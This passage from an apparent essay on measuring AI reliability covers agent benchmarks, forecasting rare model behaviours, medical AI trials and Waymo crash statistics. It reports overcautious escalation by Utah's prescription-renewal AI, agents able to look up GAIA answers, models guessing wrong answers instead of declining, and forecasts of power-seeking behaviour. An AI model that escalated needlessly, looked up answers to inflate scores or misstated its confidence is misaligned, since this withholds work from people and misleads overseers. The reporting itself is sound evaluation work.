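In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, gave each tool call a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model judged safety. The team left the safety score out of the overall score because averaging it with the others could hide a rare disaster.

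Their measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0 if half succeed. A statistical error in the February version gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The team has since corrected it, so the consistency figures in early coverage of the study are out of date.

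Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could lower their accuracy. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

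Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists the scores behind this conclusion. The least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and scored 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate succeeded 80.0% of the time and scored 0.85. About four-fifths of the difference in reliability comes from predictability, which is hard to interpret because an agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. An agent that becomes more accurate but stays just as overconfident therefore appears more predictable, so the true gain in reliability may be even smaller than the overall scores suggest.

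Other features of the scores can instead produce a flat trend despite real improvement. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, which left little room for progress. Consistency falls before it rises as an agent improves, because an agent scores 1 on a task it always fails, 0 when it succeeds half the time, and 1 again only when it always succeeds. The least accurate agent had a higher outcome consistency than ten of the others, largely because it failed so consistently. The pass^k metric is easier to interpret because consistent failure does not raise it.

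In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. If the overall score kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt it will because, like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be as hard as the last. They also think autonomous agents in high-stakes work need three to five nines of accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and that language-model agents are not on track to get there. Five runs per task cannot test either belief, since every agent in the study was still below one nine.

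### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found in 2025 that the other 24 contained errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. When they compared the clean tasks with the full set, accuracy was higher for every agent on the clean tasks, and predictability and safety were better for nearly every agent. Wrong answer keys can lower measured predictability because they make a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

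Consistency did not reliably improve, and this may be because errors in the answer key can produce consistent results. If an agent gives the right answer five times and the key is wrong, it is marked as failing all five times, which counts as perfect consistency. The benchmark error therefore looks the same as a systematic failure of the model. In any benchmark, some of the tasks that models never solve may have this problem, and the only way to find out is to read the runs.

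Wrong answer keys also limit how many nines a benchmark can show. Suppose 2% of the tasks have a key that marks every correct answer as wrong. A model that improves from three nines to four on the other tasks raises its overall score only from 97.90% to 97.99%. Developers may also assume that all remaining failures are benchmark errors and stop examining them. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove such errors. Leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems, and the benchmark errors had helped to hide these failures.

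Evaluation errors can also make a model look better than it is. The Princeton team found that their agents could access some of GAIA's answers, either in a file stored alongside the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answer appears both accurate and consistent. The team blocked access to these sources for the final version.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

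Counting failures works badly once they are rare, but with language models, unlike with cars, researchers can sample many answers to the same query or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer. They can therefore find that a query would lead to a harmful answer once in a million attempts, without waiting for it to happen.

In the Anthropic study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to predict what would happen when a model received far more queries than the testers had tried. The risk at that scale depends on the few worst queries, so they fitted a curve to the highest probabilities in a small test set and extended it. They based the curve on extreme value theory, which testers of automated cars also use to extrapolate from near misses.

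To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10⁶. The exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the fitted curve, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts.

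Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used to fit the curve. The forecasts covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and most of those about misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but a tenfold error is as large as the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% reliability. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that the tail continues smoothly. The method is harder to apply to an agent's mistakes, because a long task can go wrong in many ways and their combined probability is hard to calculate.

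### Knowing when not to answer

A system can also become more reliable by declining the cases it would get wrong. If it fails on a share *f* of all cases, declines a share *a* of them, and those declined cases include a share *d* of its failures, its failure rate on the remaining cases is

*f*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *a*).

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of cases. If it passes 20% of the cases to a person, and these include 90% of its failures, it fails on only 1.25% of the rest, a gain of 0.9 nines of reliability. If the same 20% included 99% of its failures, it would gain another full nine. If the agent chose the cases at random, they would include only about 20% of its failures and its failure rate on the rest would stay at about 10%, so the gain depends on how well the agent can tell its likely failures from its successes.

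Many leading models still guess at questions they can't answer correctly. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures the share where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

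These rates do not show how often a model is wrong overall, because they leave out the questions it answers correctly. For example, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest wrongly would be right in 93.8% of the answers it gives. A model that answers 80% correctly and 4% of the rest wrongly would be right in 99.0% of its answers, which is 0.8 nines more, although it would leave 19% of all questions unanswered.

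Judging a whole task is harder for agents than judging a single fact. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose when they discarded the tasks on which an agent had reported low confidence. On GAIA, it rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, this worked no better for most models than discarding tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to identify their failures.

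Agents' stated confidence has become more realistic on average, but it can still fail to show which tasks should be handed off. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for the tasks it fails as for those it completes. The confidence of the most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard is almost as uninformative. If one of its successes and one of its failures are chosen at random, the success has the higher confidence only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

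Disagreement between runs is another possible warning. If an agent runs a task three times in a test copy of the database and gets three different results, a person should probably review the task. This check catches many random failures but misses systematic ones, in which the agent makes the same mistake every time. Retries and voting don't correct systematic failures either.

### How many nines a benchmark can show

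Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would be weak evidence of high reliability. If a model solved all 507 of Li and colleagues' tasks, the rule of three would give 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of similar tasks, a reliability of about 2.2 nines. A perfect score would demonstrate about 1.7 nines on GAIA's 165 questions and about one on the 26 airline tasks.

Running each task more often does not raise these limits, as Milletarì and Kundu show. If there are *M* tasks, each run *N* times, the variance of the average score as an estimate for all tasks of that kind is

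(*τ*² + *s*/*N*)/*M*,

where *τ*² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and *s* is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs shrink only the *s*/*N* part. In an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the typical error is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which makes the result look about three times as precise as it is.

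The tasks are not a random sample of the work an agent will do, though all of this assumes they are. Li and colleagues wrote their tasks from templates, with invented records and cooperative customers. Yao and colleagues worded each request so that only one outcome could be correct. Real customers change their minds, leave things out and ask for things the policy doesn't cover, but many of their requests are more routine than those in a benchmark designed to challenge leading models. Reliability in use could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark score. A company could find out by checking a random sample of its own completed tasks, though it would need about 3,000 without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

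*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for banks and similar firms, would tie every claim of reliability to a specific model version, set of tools, permissions and working conditions, so a result would apply only to the system the company had tested. The claim would expire after a fixed period, and a major change such as a new model could void it sooner. Agents would then face the same difficulty as cars with weekly software updates.

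## Clinical studies and the reliability medicine requires

Medicine requires different levels of reliability for different procedures. Breast screening misses about a quarter of cancers and doctors still recommend it, while an anaesthetic that killed one patient in a thousand would be unacceptable. The natural comparison for a medical AI system is clinicians' failure rate on the same task, with failures counted in the same way.

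### How often clinicians err

In the control group of a Swedish mammography trial, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. The radiologists found 73.8% of cancers, according to Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. German screening, which also uses two readers, found 69.9% to 71.7% between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

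Some interval cancers are not reading errors, because they grow after the scan or leave no visible sign on it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier images for 119 Swiss interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37. If the same share applied in Sweden, the two readers there caught about 90% of the cancers they could have seen, which is one nine of reliability. This may overstate how many they missed, because a tumour is easier to see once the reader knows there is one.

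The unit of exposure matters as much here as in driving. In the Swedish control group, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which puts the readers' reliability at 2.8 nines per woman screened. Measured per cancer, the same readers' reliability was 0.6 nines.

Estimates for chest X-rays differ even more. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists' reports identified 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of those with critical abnormalities. But in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a check of 25,104 routine X-rays confirmed only 35 clinically relevant misses, or 0.14%. That percentage is of all the X-rays, including normal ones, and it is a minimum because it counts only misses that the software flagged and two radiologists in turn judged important.

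*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimated that about 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error each year, and that about half of these errors could be harmful. Anaesthesia is far more reliable. *Epidemiology of Anesthesia-related Mortality in the United States, 1999–2005* (Guohua Li and colleagues, 2009) counted 8.2 anaesthesia-related deaths per million hospital stays for surgery, although it relied on death certificates, which probably miss some cases. Monitors help anaesthetists achieve this rate by showing many problems while there is still time to correct them.

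| Human task | Failure | Rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, two readers | Cancer not found at screening | 26% of cancers | 0.6 per cancer |
| Mammograms, two readers | Interval cancer | 1.76 per 1,000 women | 2.8 per woman |
| Chest X-ray reports | Abnormal X-ray reported as normal | 28% of abnormal X-rays | 0.6 per abnormal X-ray |
| Chest X-ray reports | Critical abnormality missed | 6.5% of critical X-rays | 1.2 per critical X-ray |
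| Chest X-ray reports | Confirmed relevant miss | 0.14% of all X-rays | 2.9 per X-ray |
| Outpatient diagnosis, US | Diagnostic error | About 5% of adults a year | 1.3 per adult per year |
| Anaesthesia, US | Related death | 8.2 per million surgical stays | 5.1 per stay |

### What rarity does to tests and alarms

A medical test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 99%, researchers need to test 299 patients with the disease without a single miss. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, they have to screen about 3 million people to find those 299. They also have to follow up the people whom the test cleared, because otherwise they wouldn't learn of the misses.

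Rarity also affects what an alarm means. If a share *π* of people have the disease, the probability that a flagged person has it is

sensitivity × *π* / [sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)].

The table applies this to a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| People with the disease | Screened to find 299 cases | Flagged people who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,990 | 92% |
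| 1 in 100 | 29,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 299,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.99 million | 1% |

In the last row, each detected case comes with about 100 false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the test would need a specificity of about 99.99%. As a rule, a disease that is ten times rarer requires a test with one more nine of specificity.

Researchers can avoid screening millions of people by collecting 299 known cases from hospital archives. Like importance sampling in a simulator, this method leaves out the cases nobody knows about. Archives contain only the cases that doctors recognised, and the ones everybody missed matter most for a claim of very high sensitivity.

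### Mammography with a radiologist still reading

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test so far of AI in cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

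*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced reading work by 44%. Gommers and colleagues report in the final analysis that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

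Measured in nines, sensitivity rose by only 0.13. Most of that gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening, which count toward sensitivity whether or not they would ever have caused harm. Even if interval cancers had not changed, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of real benefit.

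The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, just below the 20% rise that the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate. Each group had only 80 to 95 interval cancers. A trial with an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% fall would need about 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as MASAI. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial does not show how safe the software would be if used alone.

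Newer software may improve mainly on the easier cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. Several other systems have similar overall accuracy, which may mean that mammograms contain no more information for software to find.

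Moving to new clinics caused a different problem for Google's system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the system found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past British mammograms, while the first human reader had found 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because researchers followed the women for 39 months and so included more cancers that were found later. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data from these sites differed so much from the earlier data that the team had to reset the score at which the system flags a mammogram.

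### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

A system that reports normal chest X-rays by itself has more autonomy, but only over the cases where its confidence is highest. In the 2023 study by Plesner and colleagues, the software caught 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and 616 of 617 critical ones, far more than the radiologists' reports did. However, its confidence was high enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study.

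The same Danish group then measured how much work each level of sensitivity would save, using X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals. Of these, 1,231 were "remarkable", meaning they showed something a report should mention. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives the results at three sensitivity levels.

| Sensitivity | Remarkable X-rays wrongly cleared | Unremarkable X-rays cleared |
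|---|---|---|
| 98% | About 25 of 1,231 | 52.7% |
| 99% | About 12 of 1,231 | 47.1% |
| 99.9% | About 1 of 1,231 | 24.5% |

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% halves the work the software saves. The result for the 99.9% setting is based on a single missed X-ray, so a new sample of patients could easily give a different one.

The radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the team set the software to miss as many X-rays as they did, its mistakes were more serious. HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* gives 2.2% critical misses for the software and 1.1% for radiologists. Louis Lind Plesner, who led the study, suggested in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. Plesner concluded that software must be more sensitive than a radiologist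 to keep care equally safe.

At the stricter settings, the software alone would make fewer critical misses than the radiologists did, but patients would not necessarily have fewer missed findings overall, because radiologists would still read all the other X-rays and presumably miss as many there as before. Their reports missed 158 remarkable X-rays. At 99% sensitivity, the software would wrongly clear about 12, some of which a radiologist would have caught, so the total would be between 158 and about 170. The total could fall below 158 only if radiologists used the time saved to read the remaining X-rays better.

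Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists who see only difficult X-rays may tire sooner and lose their sense of what normal looks like. Errors would also be harder to discover, because hospitals usually find them by comparing radiologists' reports. The researchers propose that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that software clears. One such software product has European approval, but British law still requires a person to sign each report.

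### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, was the first disease for which American regulators let software make a screening decision without a clinician. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the software, IDx-DR, on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff photographed each patient's retinas, and the software decided whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Among the 819 patients with complete results, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

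The regulator thus accepted less than one nine of sensitivity. The disease usually progresses slowly, patients can be screened again a year later, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. Only 198 of the patients had the disease at the level the software is designed to detect, so its true sensitivity could have been anywhere from about 82% to 91%. The trial did not test whether the software would detect other eye diseases, because the software was not designed to do so.

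Results in ordinary practice vary widely. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy systems on past images from nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested Google's system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists checking the images. In an earlier Thai trial, Google's system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Rejecting these photographs avoided some errors, but the clinics then had to refer the patients to a specialist.

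### Medical advice from language models

A language model can give advice about almost any condition, so its sensitivity can't be measured on a single disease. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead counts potentially harmful recommendations. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and are based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Another 1,000 variants change details that should not affect the answer. Physicians rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

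The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Those rates correspond to 1.5 and 0.6 nines of reliability. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors and are hard for a doctor to notice, because an incomplete answer can look complete. All the models did worse when irrelevant details changed.

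Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model. Even advice with one nine of reliability might therefore be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but perhaps not for one whose doctor would have handled the case well.

These rates cannot be read directly as injury rates. Nobody treated a patient on the models' advice, the scoring program often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it, and the cases were hard enough that a doctor had asked a specialist about them. The benchmark is also too small to show high reliability. If a model made no severe errors on the 100 original cases, that would show only that its rate was below about 3%, and variants of the same cases add little independent evidence.

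A larger benchmark would need a cheap way to recognise harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites a study in which language models scoring harm showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues' scoring program, also built from language models, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. It probably did better because it only had to match an answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated.

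### Autonomous prescribing in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Neither state nor federal law technically allows this, but the state waived its rules and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled drugs.

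The pilot introduces autonomy in stages. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says that physicians review the system's decisions for the first 250 patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, they will then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

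In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the others, a second physician thought the renewal was appropriate, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this overly cautious in 31% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

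The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but if two competent physicians disagree on one case in ten, comparing the system with a physician cannot show whether it makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 cases or once in 10,000. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

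About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents, but a clinician had authorised every renewal. Even if the system had acted alone for 250 patients without harming any, the rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. The second stage will be no better at detecting rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous renewal once in 10,000 requests, physicians who check 10% of renewals will see, on average, one such error for every 100,000 renewals issued.

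The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April asked for it to be suspended. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. A system that doesn't know about a recent hospital stay could make the same mistake every time. The state later listed better access to health records among its improvements to the pilot, and removed one drug.

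Utah has since gone further with a drug category where mistakes do less harm. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, or 1.4 nines. That rate would be far too low for anaesthesia, but restricting the software to mild drugs limits the damage an error can do.

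### What an average can hide

Software can have a high average sensitivity and still miss every case of a rare condition. If it always misses a condition that makes up 0.5% of all abnormalities but catches 99.9% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 99.4%. The chest X-ray software in the 2024 Danish study scored 85 findings, and showing 99% sensitivity for each would take more than 25,000 positive examples in total, even if the software missed none.

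A high average can also hide low sensitivity in one group of patients. If sensitivity is 99% for most people but 80% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, the average is 98%. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity for ethnic minorities on chest X-rays. The British study of Google's mammography system found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but ruling out a small difference would require hundreds of cancer cases in each group.

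A sepsis model from Epic, whose health record software many American hospitals use, is a well-known example of the risk of relying on a developer's own figures. The model was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic's documentation had reported 76% to 83%.

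At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct. Just 7% of the sepsis patients were both flagged by the model and not treated promptly with antibiotics by clinicians, so the alerts added little to what staff already knew. In 2022, Epic released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. This should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also means that a good result in one hospital is weaker evidence of how well the next hospital's version works.

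### Referring doubtful cases, and trusting the software too much

Most of these systems pass doubtful cases to a clinician, so they need fewer nines than full autonomy would. Similarly, an uncertain language model can decline to answer, and a driverless car can ask for remote assistance. Utah's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Physicians agreed that 69% of the escalated cases, or 19% of all requests, needed a person. They also wanted more information in 9% of the cases that the system would have renewed, or about 6.5% of all requests. If the system had renewed everything, about 26% of its renewals would have been questionable. Escalation cut this to 9%, a gain of about half a nine.

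The clinician's own errors then limit the whole arrangement. Let the software fail on a share *f* of all cases and refer a share *a*, including a share *d* of its failures. If clinicians fail on a share *h* of the referred cases, the overall failure rate is

*f*(1 − *d*) + *ah*.

Suppose the software would fail on 1% of cases by itself, but it refers 20% of all cases to clinicians, including 99% of those it would fail on. It then fails on only one in 8,000 of the cases it handles alone. If clinicians get 1% of the referred cases wrong, the overall failure rate is 0.21%, and clinicians make nearly all of the errors. Making the software more reliable would then hardly help unless it also referred fewer cases.

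This calculation assumes that clinicians judge the referred cases independently. Critics usually object that clinicians trust the software too much, which is known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

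A second reader who catches 80% of the software's errors adds 0.7 nines of reliability. One who catches 20% adds 0.1, and one who catches 46% adds less than 0.3. The software was wrong more often in the experiment than it is in practice, and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer. But when errors are rarer, clinicians have more reason to stop looking for them.

The MASAI trial suggests that automation bias need not outweigh the software's benefits. Radiologists who used the software found more cancers without more false alarms, even counting any mistakes they made by trusting it. Trials that randomly assign patients can capture such mistakes because they test the software and the clinician together, unlike tests of the software alone.

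Clinicians can also trust software too little. Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians each write plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations, and they scored lower than leading models did alone. If they had adopted every recommendation from the model, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's. But physicians who accept everything the software suggests can't catch its errors.

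## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Waymo publishes enough data to compare its driverless taxis with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, against 0.21 for people driving in the same areas, which is 95% fewer. Crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that injured anyone were both 82% less frequent.

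Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts in this table are calculated from those figures. The confidence intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. Chance hardly affects the human rate, because people drive billions of miles in these areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
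|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Measured per mile, human drivers have 6.7 nines of reliability against serious crashes and Waymo has 8.0, which means Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 95% lower. Against crashes with any injury, human drivers have 5.4 nines and Waymo has 6.2. The serious-crash comparison is based on only three crashes, so the true gain could be from 0.8 to 2 nines. It also depends on police reports, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and lists it as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% to 90%.

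### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report even minor ones to NHTSA. Waymo therefore focuses its comparison with human drivers on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are harder to overlook. For the human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

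It then counts vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company counts only its own cars and their miles, so its crash rate should be compared with the second rate. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the first would make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

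NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate by 47%. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. San Francisco's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Phoenix's is 1.95. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. In the other four areas together, the reduction is about 73%.

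### Three releases in 2026

| Data through | Rider-only miles | Serious injury or death | Airbag | Any injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes grew with each release because Waymo drove more miles without having more of these crashes. In its June release, Waymo (2026) estimated 47 fewer serious crashes than people would have had, a 94% reduction, which implies three crashes instead of 50. The September release also implies three, and the 92% reduction that Waymo (2026) reported in March is consistent with that number. Over the distance Waymo drove between the last two releases, people would have had about eight serious crashes, and Waymo apparently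 had none. By the rule of three, the data from that quarter alone indicate a reduction of at least 62%.

The injury figure has hardly changed in years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far and gained about 0.05 nines relative to human drivers. Expansion into harder areas may have hidden some progress, but the gain is probably small in large part because other people cause most of the remaining crashes.

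Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, which a careful driver can do a lot to prevent, compared with an expected 404. Rear-end injury crashes were reduced less, to 88 from an expected 169, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. In 72 of them, another road user had run into the Waymo, including 48 from behind. Better software can make a car easier for other drivers to anticipate, but it can't stop a distracted driver from hitting the car at a red light.

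Waymo wrote those reports itself, and a company's account of a crash may not make clear which vehicle hit the other. Jang had a language model read crash narratives from all American operators and decide which vehicle had done the hitting. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of these from the narratives. Human readers might do better, but they have the same narratives to work from.

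### Too few miles to settle the question of deaths

Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human death rate. Waymo has driven nearly that far, 271.3 million miles, but not without deaths.

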